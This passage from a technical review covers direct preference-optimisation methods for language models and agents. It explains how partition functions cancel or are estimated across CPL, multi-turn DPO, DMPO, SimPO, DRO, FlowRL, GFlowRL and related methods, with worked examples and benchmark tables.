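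They tested CPL on six tasks with a simulated robot arm from the MetaWorld benchmark. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, cut into segments of 64 steps. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward function from the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning on the fixed dataset. When the policies received the exact positions of objects and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL outperformed earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and every possible comparison, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With images and fewer comparisons, the two performed about equally. CPL needed 2.1 million parameters and 10.2 hours of training on images, while P-IQL needed 9.6 million and 16.5 hours.

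A program that followed the regret model made the judgements in these experiments, so the results show that CPL works when its assumption holds. Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test on simulated robots that walk or hop, with 100 or 500 human judgements per dataset. They first trained a model to predict people's choices, then used it to label more pairs. The third method in the table, Preference Transformer, learns a reward with a larger network and then uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as P-IQL.

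| Dataset | Human judgements | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert data | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert data | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the bad result came from the labels, which a single person had produced by following rules planned in advance.

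### Objections and refinements

CPL scores an action by assuming perfect behaviour from then on. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that real segments come from imperfect policies, and that regret should compare the optimal policy with the one that produced the segment. If the writer of "Not" in the museum example follows the reference policy, it writes "today" half the time, so its expected score after "Not" is 1, while the optimal policy's is 1.434. The gap of 0.434 is the KL divergence of the reference policy from π* at that point, by the same identity that gave every policy's shortfall from V. Cho and colleagues prove a general version for many steps. Their method, PPL, subtracts this divergence over future steps from CPL's score, so using it requires knowing which policy produced each segment.

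They reran the MetaWorld tasks on new data, some from policies with a 50% success rate and some from a mixture of 50% and 20% policies. Averaging their success rates over the six tasks gives, in percent:

| Data | Imitating preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success level, all comparisons | 58 | 51 | 63 | 68 |
| One success level, few comparisons | 55 | 51 | 69 | 72 |
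| Mixture, all comparisons | 43 | 34 | 52 | 57 |
| Mixture, few comparisons | 44 | 40 | 58 | 66 |

PPL did best in every row, and CPL did worse than simple imitation. On the original CPL data, however, Cho and colleagues found the two methods about equal, with averages of 64% for CPL and 65% for PPL when all comparisons were available. The original data also came from policies that succeeded half the time, so imperfect policies alone can't explain CPL's poor results. The new data also probably had noisier labels, and it kept the steps after a success, which the original data had cut out. Mixing policies widened the gap between PPL and CPL by only about five points. The results show that CPL is sensitive to its data, but the reason is less clear.

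In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note that a person can judge regret only by knowing how well the best policy would do, which nobody may know in a complicated environment. They assume instead that people add up the rewards they see and then guess how the policy they are watching would continue. In the museum example, the reference policy would average 1 after "Not" and 0.5 after "Open", so a judge who guesses correctly picks "Not" with probability 0.62, compared with 0.50 under partial return and 0.69 under regret.

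SP3O collects many judgements of each pair, turns the share of wins into an estimated difference in reward, and uses that estimate to work out which way to change the policy. It uses policy ratios only as weights, to correct for the segments coming from an earlier policy, and doesn't use their logs as scores. The method doesn't require the optimal policy's formula, so it has no partition function to remove.

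The length of the segments involves a trade-off, which Assmus and colleagues express as a bound on the error in a policy's estimated score:

error ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

Here L is the number of steps per segment, N the total number of steps that people watch, γ the discount on later rewards, ν the largest possible error in people's guesses about the future, and δ the chance that the bound fails. Longer segments make the guesses matter less, but people then see fewer segments in the same time. In a test with a simulated running robot, the best length increased with N, as expected from the bound.

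On three simulated robots, SP3O beat two other methods and DPO with freshly sampled data at the longest time limit, though this result is for the best of the three segment lengths that Assmus and colleagues tried. The judges were again programs that followed the method's own model. Assmus and colleagues also trained GPT-J to write less toxic text, comparing single sentences instead of whole continuations. SP3O did better than DPO and about as well as P3O, a related method for whole outputs. With longer continuations, SP3O learned faster while the other two slowed down. A toxicity classifier scored each sentence by itself, so the judgements involved no guess about the future. SP3O needs new judgements throughout training, whereas CPL and DPO can learn from a fixed dataset.

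## Tools, unequal lengths and different inputs

An agent writes text but also receives replies from search engines, code interpreters and users, and it can't choose those replies. If the replies are random, they leave a term in the preference formula that doesn't cancel. The same happens when the two outputs in a pair respond to different inputs. Trajectories of different lengths don't cause this problem, although some papers argue that they do.

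### What a random reply adds

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive DPO for an agent whose actions alternate with replies. The state s_h is the prompt plus all earlier actions and replies, and only the finished trajectory earns a reward, u. The agent chooses its action a_h before it sees the reply, so the value of the action is an average over possible replies:

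Q(s_h, a_h) = E[V(s_{h+1})]

At the last step, Q is simply u. The formulas for V and π* keep the same form as before. Adding up the implicit rewards of the agent's actions and rearranging gives

u = β Σ log [π*(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h)] + V(s₁) + Σ (V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})])

The first term sums the log policy ratios over the agent's own actions. The second is the starting value, which cancels when two trajectories with the same prompt are compared. The third measures luck, the difference between the value after each reply and the value expected before it. If replies are deterministic, these two values are equal and the luck term is zero. Multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) assumes deterministic replies and uses the summed log ratios as the score.

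Suppose an agent emails a museum to ask for a free ticket, and the museum agrees half the time. The trajectory is worth 1 if the museum agrees and 0 if it refuses. To keep the example simple, both policies always send the same email and reply with the same thank-you note.

| | Museum agrees | Museum refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Log policy ratios | 0 | 0 |
| Starting value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Luck | 0.5 | −0.5 |
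| Reward | 1 | 0 |

A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the lucky trajectory with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The log-ratio model predicts 0.5, because the actions are the same.

Treating the whole trajectory as one output, replies included, doesn't solve this. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, do so and get a single partition function per query, which cancels. But the optimal policy in that derivation multiplies the probability of every trajectory by exp(u/β), including the part that depends on the museum. At β = 1, the probability that the museum agrees would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.73, and the agent has no way to bring that about. (Their full method also compares single actions taken in different states, where the state values don't cancel either.)

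Ignoring luck can also lead training to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent can either buy a ticket, always worth 1, or request a private tour, worth 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The request is worth 1.2 on average, so training should shift the policy towards it. But a judge who compares the two trajectories prefers the request only 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 47% of the time. M-DPO fits that percentage, so it shifts the policy towards buying the ticket.

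For random replies, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate V and adding the estimated luck to the loss as a margin. They left this for future work and noted that it would make direct preference methods harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested M-DPO on mathematics with a Python interpreter, whose output is determined by the code. Conversations fit the assumption of deterministic replies less well. The trajectories in *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), for example, contain both tool results and users' messages, and users don't always answer the same question the same way.

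### Why training ignores the tool's text

Training code stores a trajectory as one string, and the language model assigns a probability to every token in it, including the interpreter's output. Developers therefore mask the interpreter's tokens, which means leaving their log-probabilities out of the loss.

The interpreter's true probabilities don't depend on which policy is acting, so they cancel in the policy ratio, but the language model's predictions of the interpreter's text don't, because training changes them. Unless the interpreter's text is masked out of the loss, the model could reduce its loss by getting better at predicting the output of the winner's code and worse at predicting the output of the loser's, without learning to write better code. Bad code can also produce long, strange error messages, which would make up much of the sum of log ratios.

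Xiong and colleagues tested masking on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. They first fine-tuned four models on worked solutions. They then ran three rounds of preference training, in each of which they sampled 30 solutions per problem and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. In the paper, the winner and loser are swapped in the printed loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GSM8K first and MATH second.

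| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO without mask | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The choice of reference policy mattered even more for Gemma-1.1, the only model on which it was tested. The M-DPO results come from replacing the reference policy with the latest model before each round. With a fixed reference, Gemma-1.1 scored only 79.9 and 48.0. A moving reference lets the policy drift far from where it started, so the best results don't come from the KL-penalised problem that the derivation solves.

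Preference training probably made correct solutions more frequent without giving the models new abilities. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the models solved about as many problems before preference training as after it.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses the same masked sum and suggests adding a fine-tuning loss on the winner, because DPO can lower the winner's probability along with the loser's. When Xiong and colleagues added such a loss to M-DPO, Gemma-1.1's scores fell to 81.7 and 49.5. However, the loss helped a version of the model that had been fine-tuned only briefly.

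### Keeping an agent's attempts varied

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, extend M-DPO to software agents. A developer can run an agent 16 times on the same bug and keep the best attempt, but this gains little if the attempts are nearly identical. Their method, EntroPO, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. If the bonus has weight λ, the optimal policy becomes

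π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+λ)) exp(r(x,y)/(β+λ)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is again whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. In the loss, each action's score changes from β log π − β log π_ref to (β + λ) log π − β log π_ref. The starting value still cancels if replies are deterministic, which Yu and colleagues assume for running code.

If one correct solution is eight times as likely as another under the reference policy, the optimal policy with only a KL penalty keeps the ratio at 8 to 1. With the paper's settings, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the ratio falls to 8^0.91, or 6.6 to 1. Long trajectories can differ in probability by far larger factors, which the same exponent shrinks much more. This explains why EntroPO should make attempts more varied, but not why ordinary preference training makes them less varied, since in theory its optimum keeps the reference policy's proportions among equally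 good solutions.

SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix 500 real software issues. EntroPO solved the following percentages:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | EntroPO | EntroPO, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air 106B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

These figures combine the effects of preference training and the entropy bonus. To separate them, Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Coder with M-DPO. EntroPO did better even with one attempt, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. The average similarity between attempts at the same problem was 0.86 with EntroPO and 0.91 with M-DPO. In a related test with a variant for scored outputs, raising the sampling temperature did not produce the same gains.

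The best-of-16 results also depend on the rule for choosing the final attempt. After several filters, the rule picks the longest remaining trajectory on SWE-bench Verified but the shortest on SWE-bench Lite, where Yu and colleagues consider the problem descriptions less reliable. Picking the longest on Lite instead lowered one model's score from 49.2% to 47.3%.

### One constant for every state

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO doesn't carry over to several turns. Under the usual KL penalty, each state has its own partition function, and they say these cannot cancel.

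When the replies are deterministic, the normalisers cancel. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the optimal policy that multiplies π_ref(a|s) by the exponential of the immediate reward, which is correct for a single turn. With several turns, the exponent must contain Q, whose value term cancels the next state's normaliser.

In the two-token answers to "Is the museum open?", the first token earns no immediate reward, so a policy based on immediate rewards writes "Not" and "Open" equally often. The token log ratios then add up to 0.566 for "Not today" and 0.380 for "Open tomorrow", a gap of 0.186, although the true reward gap is 1. With Q in the exponent, the gap is 1, as in the earlier table.

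Unequal lengths don't change this, because a trajectory of two turns and one of ten each leave a single starting value. Discounting later rewards doesn't change it either, as long as the KL penalty is discounted at the same rate γ. The log ratio at step t then gets a weight of γ^t, and the values still cancel.

The method that Shi and colleagues propose, DMPO, changes the penalty instead. It penalises differences in state-action occupancy, d(s,a), which is the share of its steps that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The optimum has a familiar form:

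d*(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z

The shares add up to one over all states and actions together, so Z is the same for every state, and each step's reward contains the same constant, β log Z. Without discounting, the total reward of a T-step trajectory contains T copies of this constant, so some copies remain when the totals of two trajectories of different lengths are subtracted. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's total reward by its length, or by a discounted version of its length. Each result then contains one copy of the constant, which cancels in the subtraction.

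With this division, judges are assumed to compare average reward per step instead of total reward. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. A success that takes ten steps has an average reward of 0.1, so the model predicts that a judge prefers it to a failure 52% of the time, compared with 73% if judges compare total reward.

DMPO also gives early actions more weight, because the occupancy of a state depends on every action that led to it. Counting steps from zero, the weight on the log ratio at step t is

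γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

For a four-step trajectory with γ close to 1, the weights are about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As γ approaches zero, only the first action counts.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that reaches the target occupancy. In the museum example, every policy spends half its steps on first tokens and half on second tokens. At β = 1, the formula gives target shares of 25% and 75%, because only second tokens earn rewards. To match the target, a policy would have to write "Not" in 12% of its steps and continue from "Not" in 52%, which is impossible. Shi and colleagues regard their loss as a good approximation in such cases.

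They compared it with DPO on three simulated tasks: shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). The winners were expert trajectories. The losers came from a fine-tuned model and included many with repeated actions or meaningless words. The average rewards were:

| Task | Llama-2 7B, DPO | Llama-2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
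| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small amounts. After the researchers removed the noisy losing trajectories, it scored 0.701 on WebShop with Llama-2, against 0.698 for ETO, an earlier method that applies the DPO loss to trajectories. On ScienceWorld it led by 0.724 to 0.685 on familiar tasks and by 0.617 to 0.611 on new ones.

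DMPO's gains may have little to do with the partition function. The best γ on WebShop was small when the losing trajectories were noisy and large when they were clean, which suggests that DMPO helps by giving less weight to late, noisy steps.

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, found no advantage for DMPO over ETO on SOTOPIA, a test in which agents pursue social goals through conversation. Trained on the same data, ETO averaged 5.45 and DMPO 5.43. They also object that DMPO's division by length is a heuristic and that it counts the discount twice.

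SDPO takes segments with equal numbers of turns from the two conversations, beginning at the turn where the losing conversation went wrong. The constant then cancels without any division. Under the usual KL penalty, however, equal length isn't what matters. The segments share a starting value, but they may stop before the conversation ends, which leaves two different end values, and the other speaker's replies are random. SDPO averaged 5.63, the best result in the comparison, but it also used different training pairs, so the score doesn't show that its derivation is better.

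### Dividing by the number of tokens

Olmo 3 and LFM2 use a simpler kind of length normalisation, the average log ratio per token. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, also drops the reference policy and requires the winner to lead by a margin m:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − m)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y.

The practical argument for averaging is that, without it, small changes spread over a long answer can build up enough margin to satisfy the loss. In ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 requires log ratios that add up to 10, which is an average of 0.2 per token for a 50-token answer but only 0.02 for a 500-token answer. With averaging and β = 5, both answers need an average of 0.2 per token for the same reward.

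Averaging changes which policy corresponds to a given set of rewards. If the normalised scores reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, the policy must be

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| (r(x,y) − c(x)) / β)

where c(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels just as V(x) does. But this policy isn't the optimum under a KL penalty, since a longer answer in effect has a smaller β.

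In the three-response example at β = 1, response C has a probability of 0.529 if every response is one token long. If C has two tokens and the others one, its probability rises to 0.673. If A is the two-token response instead, A's probability falls from 0.179 to 0.080. The predicted preferences are identical in all three cases. So for given preferences, averaging makes good long answers more likely and bad long answers less likely, rather than simply favouring short ones.

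Shi and colleagues say their derivation explains why length normalisation works in SimPO. That explanation is doubtful, because the leftover constant arises only under an occupancy penalty. In ordinary DPO, Z(x) cancels whatever the responses' lengths, and DMPO divides by the number of turns rather than tokens.

The DMPO paper has some evidence that length matters. It sorts the noisy losing trajectories on ScienceWorld into three groups by length and trains Mistral on equal numbers of pairs from each. Performance with DPO fell quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while performance with DMPO held up. But DMPO also gives less weight to late steps, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

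A normalised loss can't correct for judges who favour long answers, because that bias is already in the labels. Longer outputs aren't always a fault. Ma and colleagues found that every preference method they tested made agents write more than imitation alone did, and they argue that social tasks often need more words. When they stopped conversations after ten turns to equalise the amount of text, SDPO still did better than the other multi-turn methods.

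### One answer, two inputs

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe things that aren't in them. To make a model rely more on the image, some developers pair one answer with both the original image and an altered copy, such as a cropped or noisy version. They then train the model to give the answer a higher log policy ratio with the original than with the copy.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that the partition function doesn't cancel in such a pair, because each image has its own. For images m₁ and m₂, a text prompt x and an answer y, the gap in reward is

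r(m₁,x,y) − r(m₂,x,y) = β log [π*(y|m₁,x) / π_ref(y|m₁,x)] − β log [π*(y|m₂,x) / π_ref(y|m₂,x)] + V(m₁,x) − V(m₂,x)

The usual loss omits the last two terms. Suppose the first image gives responses A, B and C their usual rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the second image reverses these rewards, and the reference probabilities are the same for both. At β = 1, the soft values are 1.027 for the first image and 1.550 for the second. The reward of C is 2 higher with the first image, so the Bradley-Terry probability that C is preferred with the first image is 0.88. The log ratio of C is 2.52 higher with the first image, so using the log ratios alone gives a probability of 0.93.

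Leaving out the soft values changes only the weight on each pair, not the direction of training, because neither value depends on the policy being trained. The weight becomes σ(−u) instead of σ(−(u + c)), where u is the gap between the implicit rewards and c is the difference between the soft values. One could also justify the usual loss by assuming that labels reflect how each answer compares with the best score achievable for its image, as in the regret model. But usually no judge makes choices that could test this assumption, because developers simply label the original image as the winner.

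Liu and colleagues' method, SymMPO, finds a second image similar to the first and generates a good answer for each. It then compares the two answers once with each image, and the answer generated for that image should be preferred. Both answers in each comparison have the same input, so the partition function cancels. Another term in the loss pushes the margins of the two comparisons towards the same size, and a third keeps the good answers' probabilities from falling.

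They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs with ordinary DPO, with mDPO, which compares one answer across two images, and with SymMPO:

| Benchmark | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| MMStar, overall score | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
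| Object-HalBench, hallucination rate | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

SymMPO did better than mDPO on all five benchmarks, but by 2 points or less on four of them. The larger gain, on MMHal-Bench, amounts to seven of its 96 questions. On Object-HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions, ordinary DPO was clearly best. Liu and colleagues suspect that their automatically generated training answers contained errors about fine details.

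SymMPO also uses a good answer for the second image, which mDPO lacks. Removing the symmetric comparisons raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7% to 50.0%, but removing the term that equalises the margins raised it more, to 54.2%. The gains may therefore come as much from the extra answers and loss terms as from cancelling the partition function.

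## Learning, sampling or cancelling the partition function for scored outputs

Feedback often scores a single output instead of comparing two. For example, a user clicks thumbs up on a chat answer, or a program passes eight of ten tests. Scored outputs are more plentiful than labelled pairs, but V(x) no longer cancels as it does between two answers to the same prompt. A developer can train a network to predict V(x), estimate it from samples, or score several outputs for the same prompt so that it cancels.

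### Regression on a single output

For each output separately, the reward equals the optimal policy's implicit reward plus V(x). This suggests a regression. Put the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and penalise the squared difference between the two sides:

loss = ½ [r(x,y) − V(x) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]²

Xu and colleagues note that minimising this loss gives the optimal policy if we know Z(x) exactly and the network can represent that policy. Zhang (2026) proves in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the scored outputs may come from any source that covers all possible outputs.

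Suppose we use V(x) + ε instead of V(x). The target for every output of that prompt then falls by ε, so training pushes all their probabilities down, or up if ε is negative. The gradient gains a term proportional to ε times the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the training outputs. If the outputs come from the policy being trained, that average is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the error doesn't change the gradient on average. If they come from a fixed dataset or an earlier policy, the average is usually not zero, and the error biases the result.

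Take the three-response example at β = 1, with training outputs drawn from the reference policy. Minimising the loss with different values of V gives these policies:

| V used | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.527, too low by 0.5 | 0.249 | 0.330 | 0.422 |
| 1.027, correct | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 1.527, too high by 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.206 | 0.680 |

No policy can hit targets that are all too high or all too low, so the fit is a compromise, too flat when V is too low and too sharp when V is too high. A real dataset contains very few of the possible outputs for any prompt, so probability can also move to or from unscored outputs. If C were the only scored answer and we set V to 3, its target would be 2 − 3 = −1, and training would make C less likely even though it is the best answer.

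### A second network for V

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces direct reward optimisation (DRO), which trains a second network to predict V(x) from the prompt and minimises the loss above over both networks at once. Richemond, Tang and colleagues prove that π* and the true V are the only pair that minimises this loss, provided the data covers the same outputs as the reference policy. For a given policy, the best value for V(x) is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the outputs in the data.

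The prediction is never perfect, so they also bound the damage. Let μ be the policy that wrote the data, V the prediction, π_V the policy fitted to it, and V′ the best value for that policy. Then for every output

|log (π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max |(V′(x) − V(x)) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where the maximum is over outputs. The right-hand side is zero if the prediction is correct, and also if the fitted policy is the one that wrote the data. Dividing by β makes the same error more costly under a weak penalty. For the first row of the table the bound is 0.76, while the largest actual error is 0.33.

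DRO's main drawback is that it needs an extra network to predict V. Richemond and colleagues tried having the policy network do this instead, but in short runs with a 770-million-parameter model, this lowered the win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, arrive at almost the same loss from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to their reward. Researchers in that field call it trajectory balance:

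loss = [log Z(x) + log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]²

Apart from a constant factor, this is DRO's loss. FlowRL predicts log Z(x) with a small three-layer network that takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt as input. Unlike DRO, it samples new outputs during training. It also divides the log policy ratio by the output's length, because long chains of reasoning otherwise caused exploding gradients. Since the outputs come from a slightly older policy, FlowRL weights them to correct for the difference. Without those weights, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.6 to 26.7.

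*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the learned partition function contributes anything. They replaced the network's output with random numbers of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the values it normally produces. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 with the random numbers, slightly higher than with the network. They argue that a new network can't learn much in the few hundred steps this kind of training lasts. At 32 billion parameters, however, the random numbers lowered the score from 48.4 to 44.7.

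The result at 7 billion parameters has another possible explanation. FlowRL rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1 and then multiplies them by 15, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 is comparatively small. The outputs also come from a recent copy of the policy, so an error shared across them nearly averages out. The test therefore doesn't show that errors in Z are harmless with a fixed dataset.

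The network can also make training unstable. In the public log of one FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found gradient norms above a million in 55 of 421 steps. They found none in a run of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with the average of its group. FlowRL also failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

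### Estimates from a few samples

A developer who has several scored outputs per prompt can do without the second network. If they come from the reference policy, we can average exp(r/β) over them and take the log. Suppose four samples in the three-response example turn out to be A, A, B and B. At β = 1,

estimate of Z = (1 + 1 + 2.718 + 2.718) / 4 = 1.859

which makes V 0.620 instead of 1.027. C is missing from 41% of such samples, so this is not unusual bad luck. B's target is now 1 − 0.620 = 0.380, so training tries to raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.439, although the optimal policy would lower it slightly to 0.292. At β = 0.1, the same four samples give B a target probability of 0.6, while its optimal probability is 0.00007.

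Zhang points out that with one sample, the estimate of V equals the observed reward. The target is then zero whether the output was good or bad, so the method learns nothing.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, estimate Z from the scored responses already in a dataset. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), uses the same regression with

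estimate of Z(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

where the sum covers the listed responses to x. This is part of the full sum over all outputs, not an average over samples. With only A and B listed, it gives 0.5 + 0.815 = 1.315, and the target probabilities become 0.5/1.315 = 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. These add up to one, which leaves nothing for C. The formula always has this effect, so an exact fit would make the policy write only responses from the dataset. With a single listed response the reward drops out, and the target probability is 1 however bad the response is. In practice, limited training and generalisation across prompts keep a network far from an exact fit.

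Outputs from the current policy can also serve, if we weight each one by how much likelier it is under the reference:

estimate of Z(x) = (1/n) Σ_i [π_ref(y_i|x) / π(y_i|x)] exp(r(x,y_i)/β)

This importance-weighted estimate improves as training proceeds. Once π equals π*, every term is exactly Z, so a single sample is enough. For C the term is (0.2/0.529) × 7.389 = 2.79, and for A it is (0.5/0.179) × 1 = 2.79. Early in training, the estimate has the same problem with missing responses as a plain average. For long outputs, the weights can also differ by many orders of magnitude, so one sample may dominate the average.

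GFlowRL, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in place of FlowRL's network, takes the logs of these terms first and then averages them:

group average = (1/n) Σ_i [r(x,y_i)/β − log (π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x))]

Apart from sampling noise, this estimate equals the policy's score (reward minus penalty) divided by β, so it stays below log Z until the policy is optimal. But averaging logs avoids the extreme values that make Z hard to estimate by sampling.

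Average scores on the six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Handling of Z | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | not used | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | not used | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | learned network | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| GFlowRL | group average | 40.9 | 50.4 |

GFlowRL also trained stably on both mixture-of-experts models. With Qwen3-30B-A3B it averaged 78.3, compared with 75.8 for GRPO and 74.5 before training. With Qwen3-235B-A22B it reached 83.4 after 30 steps, while GRPO reached 82.4 after 100.

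The comparison with FlowRL doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the network. The scores for the three older methods match those Zhu and colleagues published, from runs in which GRPO and FlowRL sampled 8 outputs per prompt. GFlowRL sampled 16, and the two papers list different sampling settings for the tests. GFlowRL also limits how far any one output can be from balance. Without that limit, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.0, so replacing the network may account for little of the gain.

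### Cancelling within a group

Write d for an output's reward minus its implicit reward:

d_i = r(x,y_i) − β log (π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x))

Under the optimal policy, d equals V(x) for every output. Instead of checking each d against V(x), a developer can check whether the d values in a group are equal to one another. The loss is then their variance:

loss = (1/K) Σ_i (d_i − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average of the K values. Adding any constant to all of them changes nothing, so V(x) never has to be known. Zhang derives the same loss from the single-output regression by replacing V(x) with whatever number fits the prompt's outputs best, which is d̄. The gradient is

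gradient = −(2β/K) Σ_i (d_i − d̄) ∇ log π(y_i|x)

The weights d_i − d̄ sum to zero, so they never push all the outputs' log-probabilities in the same direction. If the group is A, B and C and the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the weights are −1, 0 and 1.

Several methods use this idea. Work on generative flow networks knows it as the variance form of trajectory balance. Group variance policy optimization (GVPO), published in 2025, starts from the observation that Z(x) drops out of the gradient whenever the weights in a group add up to zero, and arrives at the same variance. REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses two outputs:

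loss = [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − (h(y₁) − h(y₂))]²

where h is the implicit reward. For two outputs the variance is a quarter of this loss, and for larger groups it is proportional to the sum of the REBEL losses over all pairs.

Unlike DPO, REBEL fits the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. For a single record of C and B with rewards of 2 and 1, REBEL's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, while DPO's loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. A response missing from the samples also does less harm here than in an estimate of Z. With samples A, A, B and B, the variance loss trains the policy to make B's implicit reward exceed A's by 1, which is correct whatever C's reward is.

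Keeping the size of the reward gap doesn't guarantee better results. Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. REBEL raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 26.1%, but DPO, which used only the order of the two programs, raised it to 30.2%. They point out that a relative loss can make a good output less likely because its partner is slightly better, or make a bad one more likely because its partner is worse.

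Liu and colleagues report that the plain variance loss barely improved the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, from 23.0 to 25.3. This is hard to reconcile with GFlowRL's 40.9, since subtracting the group average gives nearly the same gradient as the variance. The difference probably comes from GFlowRL's stabilisers (its limit on outliers, its weights for older samples and its division by length), so it is weak evidence about how best to remove Z.

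Cancelling needs at least two scored outputs per prompt, which is slow when an agent's attempt takes several minutes. Zhang's method, KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO), needs only one. A shared error in V matters only if the average push over the training outputs isn't zero, and KLPO makes that average zero by construction. It takes the push on each token and subtracts the average push over all the tokens the sampling policy could have produced at that point. A developer can compute this average from next-token probabilities or estimate it by drawing a few extra tokens, without generating another complete output.

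This also works when tools give random replies. However, the optimum differs from π* because KLPO evaluates each token by how the sampling policy would continue. Like token-level DPO, it doesn't assume the best continuation after each token. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

### KTO and outputs marked good or bad

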